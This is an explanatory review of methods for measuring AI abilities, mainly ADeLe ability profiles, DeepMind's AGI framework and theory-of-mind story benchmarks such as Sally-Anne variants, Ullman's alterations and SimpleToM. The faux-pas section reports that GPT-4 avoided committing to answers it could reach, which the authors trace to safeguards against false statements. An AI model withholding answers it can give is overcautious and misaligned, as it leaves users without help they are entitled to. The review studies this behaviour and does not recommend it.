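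But the improvement could also come from better logical reasoning. The selection rule only requires the other ratings to be lower than the one for mind modelling. An item at level 4 for mind modelling can be at level 3 for logical reasoning, and a model that used to fail it because of the logic may now pass. Its mind-modelling score would rise even if it had become no better at understanding people. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need items that demand a lot of mind modelling and very little logical reasoning.

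By August 2026, 21 models had profiles. The best scores have risen with release date in every group of abilities, nearly always in a straight line, and at least one model has passed level 5 in each group. The best models overtook roughly the top fifth of 13- and 14-year-old students between the middle of 2023 and the middle of 2024. That comparison covers only seven of the ten groups of abilities and relies on 183 questions from TIMSS, an international school test in mathematics and science.

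The trend in volume is the easiest to interpret because volume is measured in human working time. Each level above the lowest stands for about ten times as much time, and level 5 means at least 16 hours. A straight line on this scale therefore means that the length of tasks models can do has grown exponentially, as METR also found. The other abilities have no natural unit, so Gregory Lewis's objection to the intervals on Epoch's scale applies to them too.

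### Weaknesses of the scores

ADeLe's scales have no upper limit in principle, but no item in the current set is rated above 5. The strongest models' scores therefore come from extending the fitted curve beyond the data to the level where it crosses 50% success, which can give a better model a lower score. For example, if model A succeeds on 95% of level-4 items and 90% of level-5 items, a curve through those two points crosses 50% at about 7.9. If model B succeeds on 97% of level-4 items and the same 90% of level-5 items, its curve is steeper and crosses 50% at about 6.7. The real fit uses more levels, which reduces the effect, but only writing harder items would fix the problem.

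All the items are text, and the models had no access to tools, so the scores don't measure whether a system can read a facial expression or work with a colleague over a week. The 21 profiles leave out several model families, including Anthropic's Claude, so the most capable systems may be better than the charts show.

Another problem is that the ratings come from a language model. If GPT-4o misjudges how much social understanding a story requires, the mistake carries over into every mind-modelling score. Random mistakes would partly cancel out over thousands of items, but a consistent tendency, such as giving high ratings to any story with several characters, would not. Zhou and colleagues also tried DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of Llama as annotators, but language models may share some misconceptions about people, so human ratings remain the more important check.

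The method can give misleading scores to systems with uneven abilities because it assesses one ability at a time. Suppose a story about a contract dispute is rated level 4 for mind modelling and level 3 for legal knowledge. A system that is excellent at understanding people but knows almost no law will probably fail, and this will count as a failure of mind modelling.

Memory can cause the opposite error. A rating describes what an item demands of someone who works out the answer, but a system may simply recall the Sally-Anne story. The selection rule keeps that story because its atypicality rating is low, so a recalled answer would still count as a success at level 4 for mind modelling. The rule would exclude a new and unusual story at level 4 if its atypicality were also at level 4 or above. The remaining items could therefore be more familiar than the average item at the same mind-modelling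 level.

### Anchoring the levels to the world's population

A mind-modelling score of 4 doesn't tell us how many people could do as well. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, tried to connect ADeLe's levels to the share of the world's population that would succeed. Zhou and colleagues had a rule of thumb for this, which Romero and colleagues write as

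share who succeed = √10 × 10^(−level)

The share of people expected to succeed falls tenfold with each level, from about 32% at level 1 to 3% at level 2, 0.3% at level 3 and 0.03%, or about one person in 3,000, at level 4. But most of the children without a diagnosis in Baron-Cohen and colleagues' study passed the Sally-Anne test, so either the test belongs much lower than level 4 or mind-modelling levels don't correspond to rarity in this way.

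To check the rule, Romero and colleagues collected items with known human success rates from five sources, including the school tests PISA and TIMSS and a set of free reasoning tests called ICAR. Schoolchildren and volunteers who take online tests do not represent humanity, so the researchers gave language models each item, its success rate, and descriptions of the test takers and the world's population. They asked the models to estimate how many people worldwide would get the item right, allowing for age, schooling, language and what people forget after they leave school.

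These estimates can't be checked directly because no representative sample of the whole world has taken the tests. Romero and colleagues instead tried the method on a smaller problem. They gave the models results from one subgroup, such as younger participants, and asked them to estimate the success rate of everyone who had taken the same test. On ICAR, the estimates were off by an average of 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with nearly 7 when using the subgroup's own success rate as the estimate.

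On TIMSS, which covers many countries and school systems, the estimates were off by 12 to 16 points. They correlated with the true rates at about 0.5 to 0.7, while the subgroups' unadjusted rates correlated at about 0.83, so by that measure the adjustments made the estimates worse. Romero and colleagues expect better models to close the gap. But estimating for the whole world requires much more extrapolation than estimating for a complete sample that already includes the subgroup, so the world figures are probably less reliable than either test suggests.

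Romero and colleagues used these estimates to calculate how steeply human success falls for each group of abilities. The base is the number by which the share of people who succeed is divided from one level to the next. Under the rule of thumb, the base is always 10.

| Group of abilities | Estimated base |
|---|---|
| Volume | About 32 |
| Attention | About 17 |
| Metacognition | About 6.7 |
| Knowledge | About 5.1 |
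| Comprehension and expression | About 1 |
| Spatial reasoning | About 1 |
| Mind modelling | No usable value |

If these values are right, equal scores on different abilities are not equally hard for people to reach. From level 2 to level 4, the share of people who succeed falls by a factor of about 1,000 for volume but only 26 for knowledge, and it stays almost the same for comprehension. A chart of a system's 18 scores side by side can therefore give a false picture of its strengths and weaknesses relative to people.

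For mind modelling, the fitted line slopes the wrong way, so by the models' estimates people do better on items with higher ratings. Romero and colleagues think this is probably because they had too few items at levels 3 and 4. That is plausible, since school mathematics and number series rarely involve other people's beliefs. The ratings could also be wrong. To find out, researchers would have to give people many stories that GPT-4o has rated at different levels for mind modelling and check whether the higher-rated ones are harder.

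### Google DeepMind's framework

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind propose comparing AI systems directly with people. They treat artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to match the full range of human cognition, which they divide into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

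In this framework, social cognition consists of theory of mind, social perception (reading cues such as tone of voice) and social skills, which include cooperation, negotiation, deception and persuasion. ADeLe combines these three parts into one rating. Testing them separately would show, for instance, whether a system that correctly infers what a seller wants can also negotiate a good price.

The plan is to give AI systems and people the same instructions, tools and private tasks, and have an independent party check the tasks and results. The human group should be a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished at least secondary school. A system's score on each faculty is the percentage of those people it outperforms. This puts all ten faculties in the same unit, which ADeLe's levels do not.

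However, the scores saturate once systems beat everyone in the sample, and they depend on who is in it. An average adult with a secondary education would probably score above the median of the world population that Romero and colleagues have in mind, so a system could be above the human median on one scale and below it on the other.

So far this is a plan for measurement, and the profiles in the paper are of hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues think existing benchmarks are not good enough to produce profiles of real systems, because many of the good benchmarks are public and there are large gaps in coverage of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

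To help fill the gaps, Google DeepMind ran a contest with Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) invited people to design tests for those four faculties and for executive functions. The contest ran from 17 March to 16 April and offered $200,000 in prizes, with two prizes of $10,000 for each of the five faculties and four grand prizes of $25,000.

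GAUGE, a test of metacognition, won a grand prize, according to *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026), a press release from the winners' employer, Eros Innovation. GAUGE compares a model's stated certainty with what it does next, because a model may answer instead of declining even when its stated certainty is low. The researchers tried it on eight models with questions on mathematics, logic and facts.

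Turn Bench won a prize for executive functions. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by zxsimon, one of its two designers, describes simple games whose goals or rules change halfway through. In one game, a small version of Claude identified its mistake in starting a farm that it could no longer finish in time, but concluded that it had to finish what it had started, and lost. All five people who tried the games found them easy, but Burnell and colleagues ask for a far larger, representative sample. The designer acknowledges that nobody has shown that the results hold with different prompts or carry over to real work.

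## False-belief stories: the first tests of language models' theory of mind

ADeLe's mind-modelling scores come from questions that people wrote for other purposes. A more direct approach is to give a language model the kind of story psychologists tell children. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) covers 58 papers on theory of mind in machines and finds that most of the work used false-belief tests, usually the Sally-Anne task or a close variant. Early language models did badly on these tests. In February 2023, Kosinski reported in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* that the newest model did about as well as nine-year-old children. A rebuttal followed the same month.

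### Forty stories and a stricter rule

The models had probably seen the classic stories in training, so research assistants who didn't know Kosinski's hypothesis wrote 40 new ones. Twenty were Sally-Anne stories with other people, objects and containers. The other twenty followed a second classic task, unexpected contents, in which a container's label doesn't match what is inside. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it, but she reads the label.

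The model then continued an unfinished sentence, and the first word it added served as its answer. One sentence, in which Sam opens the bag and sees what it is full of, tested whether the model had followed the facts. Two others tested its prediction of Sam's belief. After "She believes that the bag is full of", GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%. Kosinski repeated each story with the two foods swapped, and counted it as solved only if all six answers were right. The November 2022 version of GPT-3.5 solved 93% of the stories, its January 2022 predecessor solved 70%, and GPT-1 and GPT-2 solved almost none.

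But the character was mistaken in all of these stories, so a model could pass by repeating the label or by assuming that characters are always wrong. After criticism from reviewers and other researchers, Kosinski removed possible clues from the stories and added controls in which the character's belief is true. The revised study, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), uses four forms of each story. For the popcorn story, Kosinski generated 1,000 answers per form from ChatGPT-4, the strongest model he tested.

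| Form of the story | What Sam should believe | ChatGPT-4's answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| False belief: Sam reads the wrong label and doesn't look inside | Chocolate | 100% |
| Open container: Sam looks inside, then reads the label | Popcorn | 88.5% |
| Correct label: the label says "popcorn" | Popcorn | 99.7% |
| Informed character: a cousin tells Sam to ignore the label, and she believes him or her | Popcorn | 99.6% |

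Swapping the foods makes eight versions of each story, each with one question about the facts and one about the belief. To solve a story, a model must get all 16 answers right. A system that guessed at random between the two words would solve a story once in 64 tries under the old rule and once in 65,536 under the new one.

Under the new rule, ChatGPT-4 solved 75% of the stories, about the level of six-year-olds in past studies. The GPT-3.5 version that had scored 93% now scored 20%. The model was the same, so the drop came from the revised stories and the stricter rule. Because Kosinski changed both, it doesn't show how much of the original score came from shortcuts.

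An all-or-nothing rule also makes small differences look large. If a model's mistakes are independent, a model that gets 98% of individual answers right would solve about 72% of the stories, while one that gets 90% right would solve about 19%.

The comparisons with children's ages are even less exact. Kosinski took the children's scores from earlier studies rather than giving children his own 16-answer test. He equated a score of 70% with the performance of seven-year-olds in his February 2023 draft, but with that of six-year-olds in the March draft.

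### Small changes to the stories

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) altered two stories from Kosinski's first draft so that the usual answer became wrong, then gave them to GPT-3.5. In one altered story, Sam finds a transparent plastic bag of popcorn and reads its label, which says "chocolate", but she can see the popcorn inside. GPT-3.5 still completed "She believes that the bag is full of" with "chocolate", at a probability of 95%, compared with 99% in the original story, where that answer is right.

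The second is a Sally-Anne story about a cat. John puts the cat in a basket and goes to school, Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves, and John comes back. Ullman made four changes to each story.

| Story | Change | Wrong answer | Probability GPT-3.5 gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popcorn | The bag is transparent | Chocolate | 95% |
| Popcorn | Sam can't read | Chocolate | 98% |
| Popcorn | A friend told Sam what is in the bag, and she believes the friend | Chocolate | 97% |
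| Popcorn | Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Chocolate | 87% |
| Cat | Both containers are transparent | Where John left it | 94% |
| Cat | The cat sits on the containers instead of in them, and John looks around | Where John left it | 97% |
| Cat | Mark phones John to say he will move the cat, and John believes him | Where John left it | 97% |
| Cat | The question is what Mark thinks, though he moved the cat himself | Where John left it | 99% |

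Some failures depended on how Ullman wrote the prompt. With the transparent bag, he also tried a sentence about what Sam loves eating, which reveals her belief indirectly. GPT-3.5 correctly favoured popcorn over chocolate, by 58% to 36%. Ullman had reported a failure here too in an earlier draft, but he later found that an accidental double space in the story had made the model favour chocolate.

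Ullman argues that GPT-3.5's failures on the altered stories should outweigh its success on 37 of Kosinski's 40 stories. He compares it to a machine that answers 100 questions such as 3 × 7 correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261. The machine's average is above 99%, but the one failure suggests that it has memorised answers rather than learned to multiply. In his view, GPT-3.5's failures likewise suggest that it had learned how such stories usually end, with someone looking in the wrong place.

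### Misreading the mind or misreading the scene

Some of the failures may instead come from misunderstanding the physical scene. To predict what Sam believes about the transparent bag, a reader has to infer that she sees through the plastic and recognises the popcorn. These inferences are mostly about materials and eyesight, so a system could miss one and still reason correctly about beliefs once it knew what Sam had seen. Ullman notes that the story with the cat on the box may reveal this kind of misunderstanding.

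Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-container story a little at a time to find out where models go wrong. They concluded that models often fail to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise its contents. The review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes later work in which spelling out such implications removed many of the errors on Ullman's stories.

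People make mistakes on these stories too. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave altered stories of this kind to GPT models and to 757 people. The models did poorly, as in Ullman's study, but the people also failed half of the alterations. Strachan and colleagues couldn't tell whether the mistakes in either group came from sticking to the familiar plot or from overlooking the physical details, so failing an altered story isn't enough to show that someone has no theory of mind.

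But poor understanding of the scene doesn't explain all of Ullman's results. Mark moved the cat himself, so he knows where he put it regardless of what he can see when he returns. Sam knows what is in the bag because she filled it, regardless of the label. The failures on those two stories are better evidence of pattern matching than the failure on the transparent bag. The story about Mark could be misread, though, because it ends with the statement that neither man knows what happened in the room while he was away, which a hurried reader might take to mean that Mark doesn't know about the move.

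### Irony, hints and faux pas

False belief is only one part of theory of mind. Strachan and colleagues ran five tests that psychologists use with people:

- false-belief stories of the Sally-Anne kind
- irony
- hinting, where a remark such as "It's a bit hot in here" is really a request to open a window
- strange stories, whose characters lie, joke or bluff
- faux pas, where someone says something hurtful without realising it

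Strachan and colleagues gave each test 15 times, in separate chats, to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B, an open model from Meta. About 50 people took each test, 250 in all, and further experiments brought the human total to 1,907. Four of the five tests were already public, so they wrote new items for those.

| Test | GPT-4 against people | GPT-3.5 against people | LLaMA2-70B against people |
|---|---|---|---|
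| False belief | Level, near the maximum | Level, near the maximum | Level, near the maximum |
| Irony | Better | Worse | Worse |
| Hinting | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
| Strange stories | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
| Faux pas | Worse | Worse | Better |

GPT-4's lead was clear on the strange stories, but on irony and hinting it only just reached statistical significance.

Oddly, the weakest model did best on the faux pas test. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa visits, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the test counts only "no" as correct. GPT-4 recognised that Jill would be hurt but usually replied that the story didn't make clear whether Lisa knew. The two GPT models answered that the speaker did know in only two of 349 responses.

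Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. GPT-4 might be unable to work out what Lisa knew, it might find several possibilities but be unable to rank them, or it might identify the most likely answer but avoid committing to it. To distinguish between these, they asked instead whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know. GPT-4 then got every story right, which supports the third explanation. They suggest that it avoided committing because of OpenAI's measures to stop its models from making false statements. Its first answer was also defensible, since the story doesn't specify what Lisa knew.

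However, the right answer to the new question was always "didn't know", so a model that always gave that answer would also get full marks. Strachan and colleagues therefore wrote six new stories, each in three versions. In one version the remark suggests that the speaker doesn't know, in another that the speaker does, and in the third there is no clue either way. They gave these to the models and to 900 people, one story per person.

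GPT-4's answers changed with the evidence, as people's did. When there was no clue about what the speaker knew, it said it was unsure far more often than people did, in 42 of 90 responses compared with 28 of 303. LLaMA2-70B's answers were no different when the speaker seemed to know than when there was no clue. It also reported an offensive remark in every story, including those without one. Its near-perfect faux pas score probably came from this bias rather than from understanding the speaker.

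### Beliefs about beliefs

People can also follow what one person thinks another person thinks. Street, Siy and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, tested how many such layers a model can handle. They call the number of layers the order, and they include the test-taker's own thought in the count. Working out that Ana thinks the shop is open is order two. Working out that Ana thinks Ben knows that Clara is angry is order four. (Other researchers start counting at the first character, so their numbers are lower.)

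Street and colleagues wrote seven stories of about 200 words, each with 20 true-or-false statements. Half the statements concern mental states at orders two to six. The other half are about as long and complicated, but concern plain facts about the characters and test whether the test-taker understood and remembered the story. More than 29,000 people in the United Kingdom each read one story and judged one statement. The table gives the percentage of mental-state statements that people and the two best models got right.

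| Order | GPT-4 | Flan-PaLM | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| 3 | 95% | 95% | 93% |
| 4 | 73% | 79% | 82% |
| 5 | 82% | 77% | 98% |
| 6 | 93% | 71% | 82% |
| All | 89% | 84% | 90% |

At order six, GPT-4 scored 93% and adults scored 82%. The paper's summary says that GPT-4 exceeds adults at this order, but the difference isn't significant by the paper's own statistical test. Each order has only 14 different statements, and the percentages come from asking about each one under four conditions. At order five, adults did significantly better than either model.

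Street and colleagues counted the human answer to a statement as right if most of the people who judged it were right, so the human column also doesn't show how well an average person did. If 60% of people judged each statement correctly, the human score would be 100%. The models matched a majority vote, which is usually harder than matching a typical voter. Finding out whether GPT-4 does better than the average adult would require the individual answers.

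The study also compares two models from Google, where most of its authors worked. PaLM and Flan-PaLM are the same size and had the same initial training, but Google then trained Flan-PaLM further to follow instructions. PaLM got 59% of the mental-state statements right and Flan-PaLM got 84%. The extra training may be necessary for theory of mind, or PaLM may have been bad at true-or-false questions of any kind. PaLM also got only 60% of the factual statements right, and it answered "true" much more often when the question put "true" before "false".

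### Reasoning models and altered stories

All these models are now old. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, repeated several of the tests with the reasoning models GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok-3-mini and Claude. They also ran Claude with its reasoning turned off. On Sally-Anne stories, including ones about what one character thinks another believes, Grok-3-mini made the only mistake.

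Ullman's stories may be in newer models' training data, so de Haan and colleagues wrote a new story for each of his alterations. In one, Jake finds a see-through shoe box that is full of toys but labelled "nike shoes". In another, Adu puts a flower on a chest, and Lin moves the flower onto a suitcase while Adu is at school. A model got full marks only if both its answer and its reasoning were right. The table averages scores across the two questions on each story.

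| Alteration | Claude | Claude, reasoning off | GPT-5 | DeepSeek R1 | Grok-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| See-through box with a wrong label | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Character can't read | 100% | 75% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Friend tells the truth about the box | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Character wrote the wrong label | 100% | 50% | 75% | 100% | 75% |
| Object moved between transparent containers | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
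| Object on, not in, the furniture | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Character hears about the move by phone | 100% | 75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The models did much better than GPT-3.5 had done on Ullman's stories, but nearly all of them failed on two of the alterations. De Haan and colleagues suggest that these two require the reader to picture the scene. The wording of the stories gives this explanation some support. The shoe-box story states that one can see what is inside, and the models mostly used that information. The story with transparent containers mentions an aquarium and a clear plastic bag but leaves the reader to work out that Adu will notice the flower.

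The story about the chest and suitcase is harder to interpret. In Ullman's version, John looks around the room when he returns. The new version leaves this out, so one could argue that Adu goes straight to the chest. But Claude's summary of its reasoning suggests another cause for its answer. It called the story a "classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look where he had left the flower. This looks like the habit Ullman suspected in GPT-3.5. De Haan and colleagues consider that possibility but think the need to picture the scene is a better explanation.

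They conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, but doesn't give them a new way of thinking about minds. In one of their examples, Jake puts toys in a box and writes "nike shoes" on it himself. Claude, with reasoning turned off, answered that Jake would believe the label. When asked why, it corrected itself and explained that Jake knew what he had put there, so it evidently had the information but hadn't used it at first.

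The evidence for this conclusion is thin. Claude earned 71% of the marks on the altered stories with reasoning and 50% without, but these scores come from only 14 questions, with one story per alteration. Claude with reasoning turned off also differs from a model that never had reasoning training. The failures may not persist in the stronger models released since GPT-5.

In the same paper, De Haan and colleagues also reprint scores that complicate the claim about reliability. The scores come from Kim and colleagues (2025), who used reworded Sally-Anne stories, some with mistaken characters and some with characters who know the facts.

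| Model | Character is mistaken | Character is right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (not a reasoning model) | 38.5% | 80.5% |
| o1-preview | 100% | 36% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 62.5% | 65.5% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 99.5% | 28.5% |

With more reasoning, o3-mini got better at false-belief stories and much worse at true-belief ones, as we would expect if it increasingly treated every character as mistaken. The full version of o1 didn't follow this pattern, since its scores on true-belief stories rose from 37% to 49% with more reasoning. Kosinski's true-belief controls matter because o1-preview would have looked perfect on false-belief stories alone.

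### Why published stories wear out

Contamination is a particular danger for these tests because articles about them usually print the story and question with the right answer and an explanation of why it is right. Street and colleagues point out that OpenAI found parts of BigBench, a large public set of tests, in GPT-4's training data.

Writing new stories protects against this only until the stories are published. Research assistants wrote Kosinski's first stories in August 2021, and the models he tested had been trained on data from before September 2021. The stories and answers have since been online, so later models may have learned them. Ullman decided not to build a larger benchmark from his alterations because developers could train on it, and in a footnote he apologises to future researchers for printing as many as he did. Street and colleagues share their stories only on request.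 De Haan and colleagues printed theirs in full, so the next team will need to write new ones.

Rewording a story also doesn't help if a model has learned the plot. All three models in Strachan and colleagues' study did almost as well on newly written false-belief stories as on the published ones, so it's unlikely that they were repeating memorized answers word for word. But the new stories kept the Sally-Anne plot. A better safeguard is to change the events themselves, as Ullman did and as later suites do with more stories.

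### A children's test for a machine

Ullman describes a dilemma posed by Kosinski's results. Either a model that passes false-belief tasks has theory of mind, or the tasks are faulty tests of it and psychologists should stop relying on them to test children.

Ullman rejects the dilemma. He thinks a test can be valid for children and still tell us little about a model, because we also know something about how each arrives at its answers. A person who can multiply six-digit numbers in their head is probably good at arithmetic in general and understands what multiplication is for. Nobody concludes this about a pocket calculator that gives the same answers. Similarly, a child who passes the Sally-Anne task has heard far less language than a model is trained on, so the child is less likely to have used a shortcut.

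The tasks may also be difficult for children and language models for different reasons. A child has to set aside what they know about where the marble is. Strachan and colleagues point out that a language model may have no perspective of its own to set aside. If so, the task lacks the difficulty for a model that it has for a three-year-old. But a child who has handled plastic bags knows without being told that people can see through them, while a model has to learn this from text.

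Kosinski, following Alan Turing and others, argues that even people who won't credit a model with theory of mind should care whether it behaves as if it had one. This is reasonable for many practical purposes. A virtual assistant is useful if it keeps track of what each person in a household knows, however it does so. But Kosinski's argument makes the altered stories more important, because a model that only imitates theory of mind in familiar stories won't behave as if it had one elsewhere. Street and colleagues, whose results were among the most favourable to the models, don't draw a strong conclusion about whether the models have what psychologists call theory of mind. Some researchers now test whether a model's predictions about other minds are consistent with one another.

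False-belief stories also test only whether a model can work out what a character thinks, while people mostly do this to decide what to do. Strachan and colleagues cite evidence that GPT models could reason accurately about beliefs but had trouble using that reasoning to make decisions.

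## SimpleToM and later story suites: shortcuts, coverage and using a belief

The test-taker in the Sally-Anne task predicts where Sally will look for her marble, but isn't asked separately what she knows. A wrong answer doesn't show whether the test-taker misjudged her belief or judged it correctly but failed to use it. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) separates these steps with several questions about each story. Other researchers have worked on two more problems with story tests: they contain patterns that let a program answer without considering anyone's mind, and they cover a narrow range of situations.

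A SimpleToM story has two sentences. One states something unusual that the main character has no way of knowing, and the other describes what the character does. For example, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary takes the can to the supermarket checkout. The model answers three questions about her.

| Question | Right answer | What the reader has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness: is Mary likely to know about the mould? | No | Nobody can see into a closed can |
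| Behaviour: will she pay for the chips or report the mould? | Pay | She will act on what she knows |
| Judgement: Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable? | Yes | Her act should be judged by what she knew |

The stories in SimpleToM avoid words such as "sees" and "believes", from which a model could infer that someone's point of view matters. They cover ten everyday situations in which one person lacks information, including second-hand goods with hidden faults, locked devices and cheating that the person didn't witness.

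Language models wrote 3,600 stories, and three crowdworkers checked each one. The workers had to pass a qualifying test, which 19 of 100 people did. Gu and colleagues kept a story only if all three workers accepted it on every point, which left 1,147 stories and 3,441 questions.

### Knowing what Mary knows and using it

Each question has two options, so guessing would score about 50%. A revised version of the paper reports results for 21 models, including these.

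| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5% | 7.6% | 29.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 98.3% | 64.4% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| o1 | 98.6% | 58.8% | 32.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

Nearly all the models correctly answered that Mary was unaware of the mould, but many predicted that she would report it, and most answered that it was unreasonable of her to pay. Newer models were not always better. GPT-5, the newest model tested, did no better at predicting behaviour than Claude 3 Opus, which is well over a year older. OpenAI's o1 did much worse than its preview version. Developers have since released much stronger models, which these results don't cover.

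Many of the judgement scores are far below 50%, so those models weren't guessing. GPT-4o called the character's action unreasonable in about 85% of the stories. Like the children who pointed to Anne's box, it seems to have answered from the facts instead of from what the character knew. Guessing would have scored higher, so a higher score doesn't always mean better understanding. Llama-3.1-8B scored 54.6% on judgement, close to what guessing would get, while the much larger Llama-3.1-405B scored only 10.0%. In a third of the stories, the smaller model got the behaviour wrong and the judgement right.

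Scores also varied between situations. Models predicted behaviour best in stories about sellers who hide the drawbacks of healthcare products. Gu and colleagues suggest that safety training has made models more alert to such topics. Three of the large models did somewhat better than usual on judgement in stories about a misleading or closed container, perhaps because these resemble the classic unexpected-contents task.

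### Reminders and hints

Gu and colleagues then tried to improve the models' answers by changing the prompts. They instructed the models to think step by step, or added a hint to consider what each person is and isn't aware of. They also tried showing each model the awareness question and its own answer before asking about behaviour or judgement.

| Help given | GPT-4o, behaviour | GPT-4o, judgement | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, behaviour | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judgement |
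|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5% | 15.3% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| Think step by step | 62.8% | 39.2% | 77.2% | 39.4% |
| Reminder of its own answer | 82.8% | 42.2% | 96.9% | 84.1% |
| Think step by step, with the awareness hint | 87.4% | 86.7% | 92.7% | 77.8% |
| Hint and reminder together | 93.5% | 94.7% | 96.9% | 96.5% |

Step-by-step reasoning helped much less on its own than with the hint about what to consider. In one story, Emily has a venomous snake in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the heavy box to the community garden. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step without the hint, it predicted that the neighbour would worry about safety and call animal control. With the hint, it took into account that the neighbour didn't know about the snake, and predicted that the neighbour would probably offer to help carry the box.

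### Three explanations for the drop

The results with the hint suggest that the models can apply what they know about a character's mind, despite their lower scores on behaviour and judgement. The hint doesn't reveal what any character knows, yet it raised GPT-4o's judgement score from 15% to 87%. The reminder is weaker evidence because it gives the model part of the solution, that Mary doesn't know about the mould.

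The models may instead have the ability but not use it unless prompted. This explanation fits the results better, and the failure would still matter in practice. In an example from Gu and colleagues, an AI assistant has read that a restaurant's burgers contain a banned growth hormone, and its user, a professional athlete, often eats there. If the assistant assumes he has heard the news too, it won't warn him. Users rarely tell an assistant to think about what each person knows, so a good score with the hint doesn't show that the assistant would warn the athlete without it.

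Ambiguous questions could also explain part of the drop. "Was that reasonable?" can mean "Was it reasonable given what Mary knew?" or "Is it a good idea to buy mouldy chips?" A model that answers the second question will say no, however well it understands Mary. The hint may then help by showing which question the tester meant. Gu and colleagues tried several other wordings on three large models, and no score rose above 30%. But the wordings they print only replace "reasonable" with terms such as "wrong" or "irresponsible", without specifying that the judgement should depend on what the character knew.

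People seem to understand the judgement question as intended. Gu and colleagues collected a human answer to each of 150 questions about 50 of the stories, and people's scores fell much less from awareness to judgement than the models' did. The sample is small, but it suggests that ambiguity is not the main cause of the models' drop in judgement, though it probably explains some of it. Ambiguity probably explains little of the drop in behaviour, because the behaviour question is much less ambiguous and GPT-5 still scored 34 points lower on it than on awareness.

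### Passing without reading minds

The character in a SimpleToM story never knows the unusual fact, so the right answer is always "no" to the awareness question and "reasonable" to the judgement question. A program that gives those two answers without reading the story scores 100% on both questions, higher than any model in the table. On the behaviour question, the wrong option often mentions the hidden problem, as in "report the moldy chips", so a program could also do well there by choosing the more ordinary action.

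The low judgement scores show that the models weren't using this shortcut. But the pattern makes high scores hard to interpret. A model that answers "no" whenever it is asked if a character knows something would score very well on awareness, which would exaggerate the gap between its awareness and behaviour scores. A future model could also reach 100% on judgement by approving of every action.

Gu and colleagues defend their choice of stories by arguing that a story whose character knows the facts can't show whether a model is reasoning about the character or about the world. That is true of such a story alone, but it works as a control when paired with the original, as in Kosinski's later study. Suppose a second version of the Pringles story gave the can a clear lid and had Mary look at the chips before walking to the cashier. The right answers would then be that she knows about the mould,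 that she will report it, and that paying would not be reasonable. A program that always answered "no" and "reasonable" would get half of the awareness and judgement questions right across the two versions, but it would never get both versions of a story right.

Soubki and Rambow (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind Needs Machine Validation*, argue that designers of theory-of-mind tests pay too little attention to this problem. Human checkers can find confusing stories and wrong answers, but they may miss a pattern spread over a thousand items. Soubki and Rambow use "machine validation" to mean any step that guards against patterns only a machine would exploit. Designers can include items on which a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer, or check the finished test for telltale patterns, such as words that appear more often in right answers than in wrong ones.

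A simple way to check for shortcuts is to train a small language model on part of the test suite and test it on the rest. The model should be too weak to do well by reasoning about minds. If it gets nearly everything right, the items probably contain a pattern it has learned, or they are much easier than the author thought.

Soubki and Rambow tried this on four benchmarks with BERT, GPT-2 and a small version of Flan-T5, which are tiny by present standards. For SimpleToM, they made sure that no scenario appeared in both the training and test data. The table gives the average accuracy of the three models.

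| Benchmark | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| SimpleToM, awareness | 100% |
| SimpleToM, judgement | 100% |
| SimpleToM, behaviour | 96.6% |
| BigToM | 96.7% without the character's initial belief, 92.8% with it |
| Common-ToM | 61.3% |
| FANToM | 65.8% on yes-or-no questions, 49.3% on multiple choice |

We would expect the perfect scores on awareness and judgement if the small models had learned to give the same answer every time. However, the method doesn't identify which pattern the models used, and Soubki and Rambow don't claim to have found it. A benchmark on which the small models score poorly may still contain shortcuts, since stronger models may find patterns that GPT-2 missed.

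They also surveyed 16 studies that introduced theory-of-mind tests for language models. Nearly all had checked for problems that people could spot, but fewer than half had carried out machine validation. The studies that reported a model beating people on any measure had all skipped machine validation.

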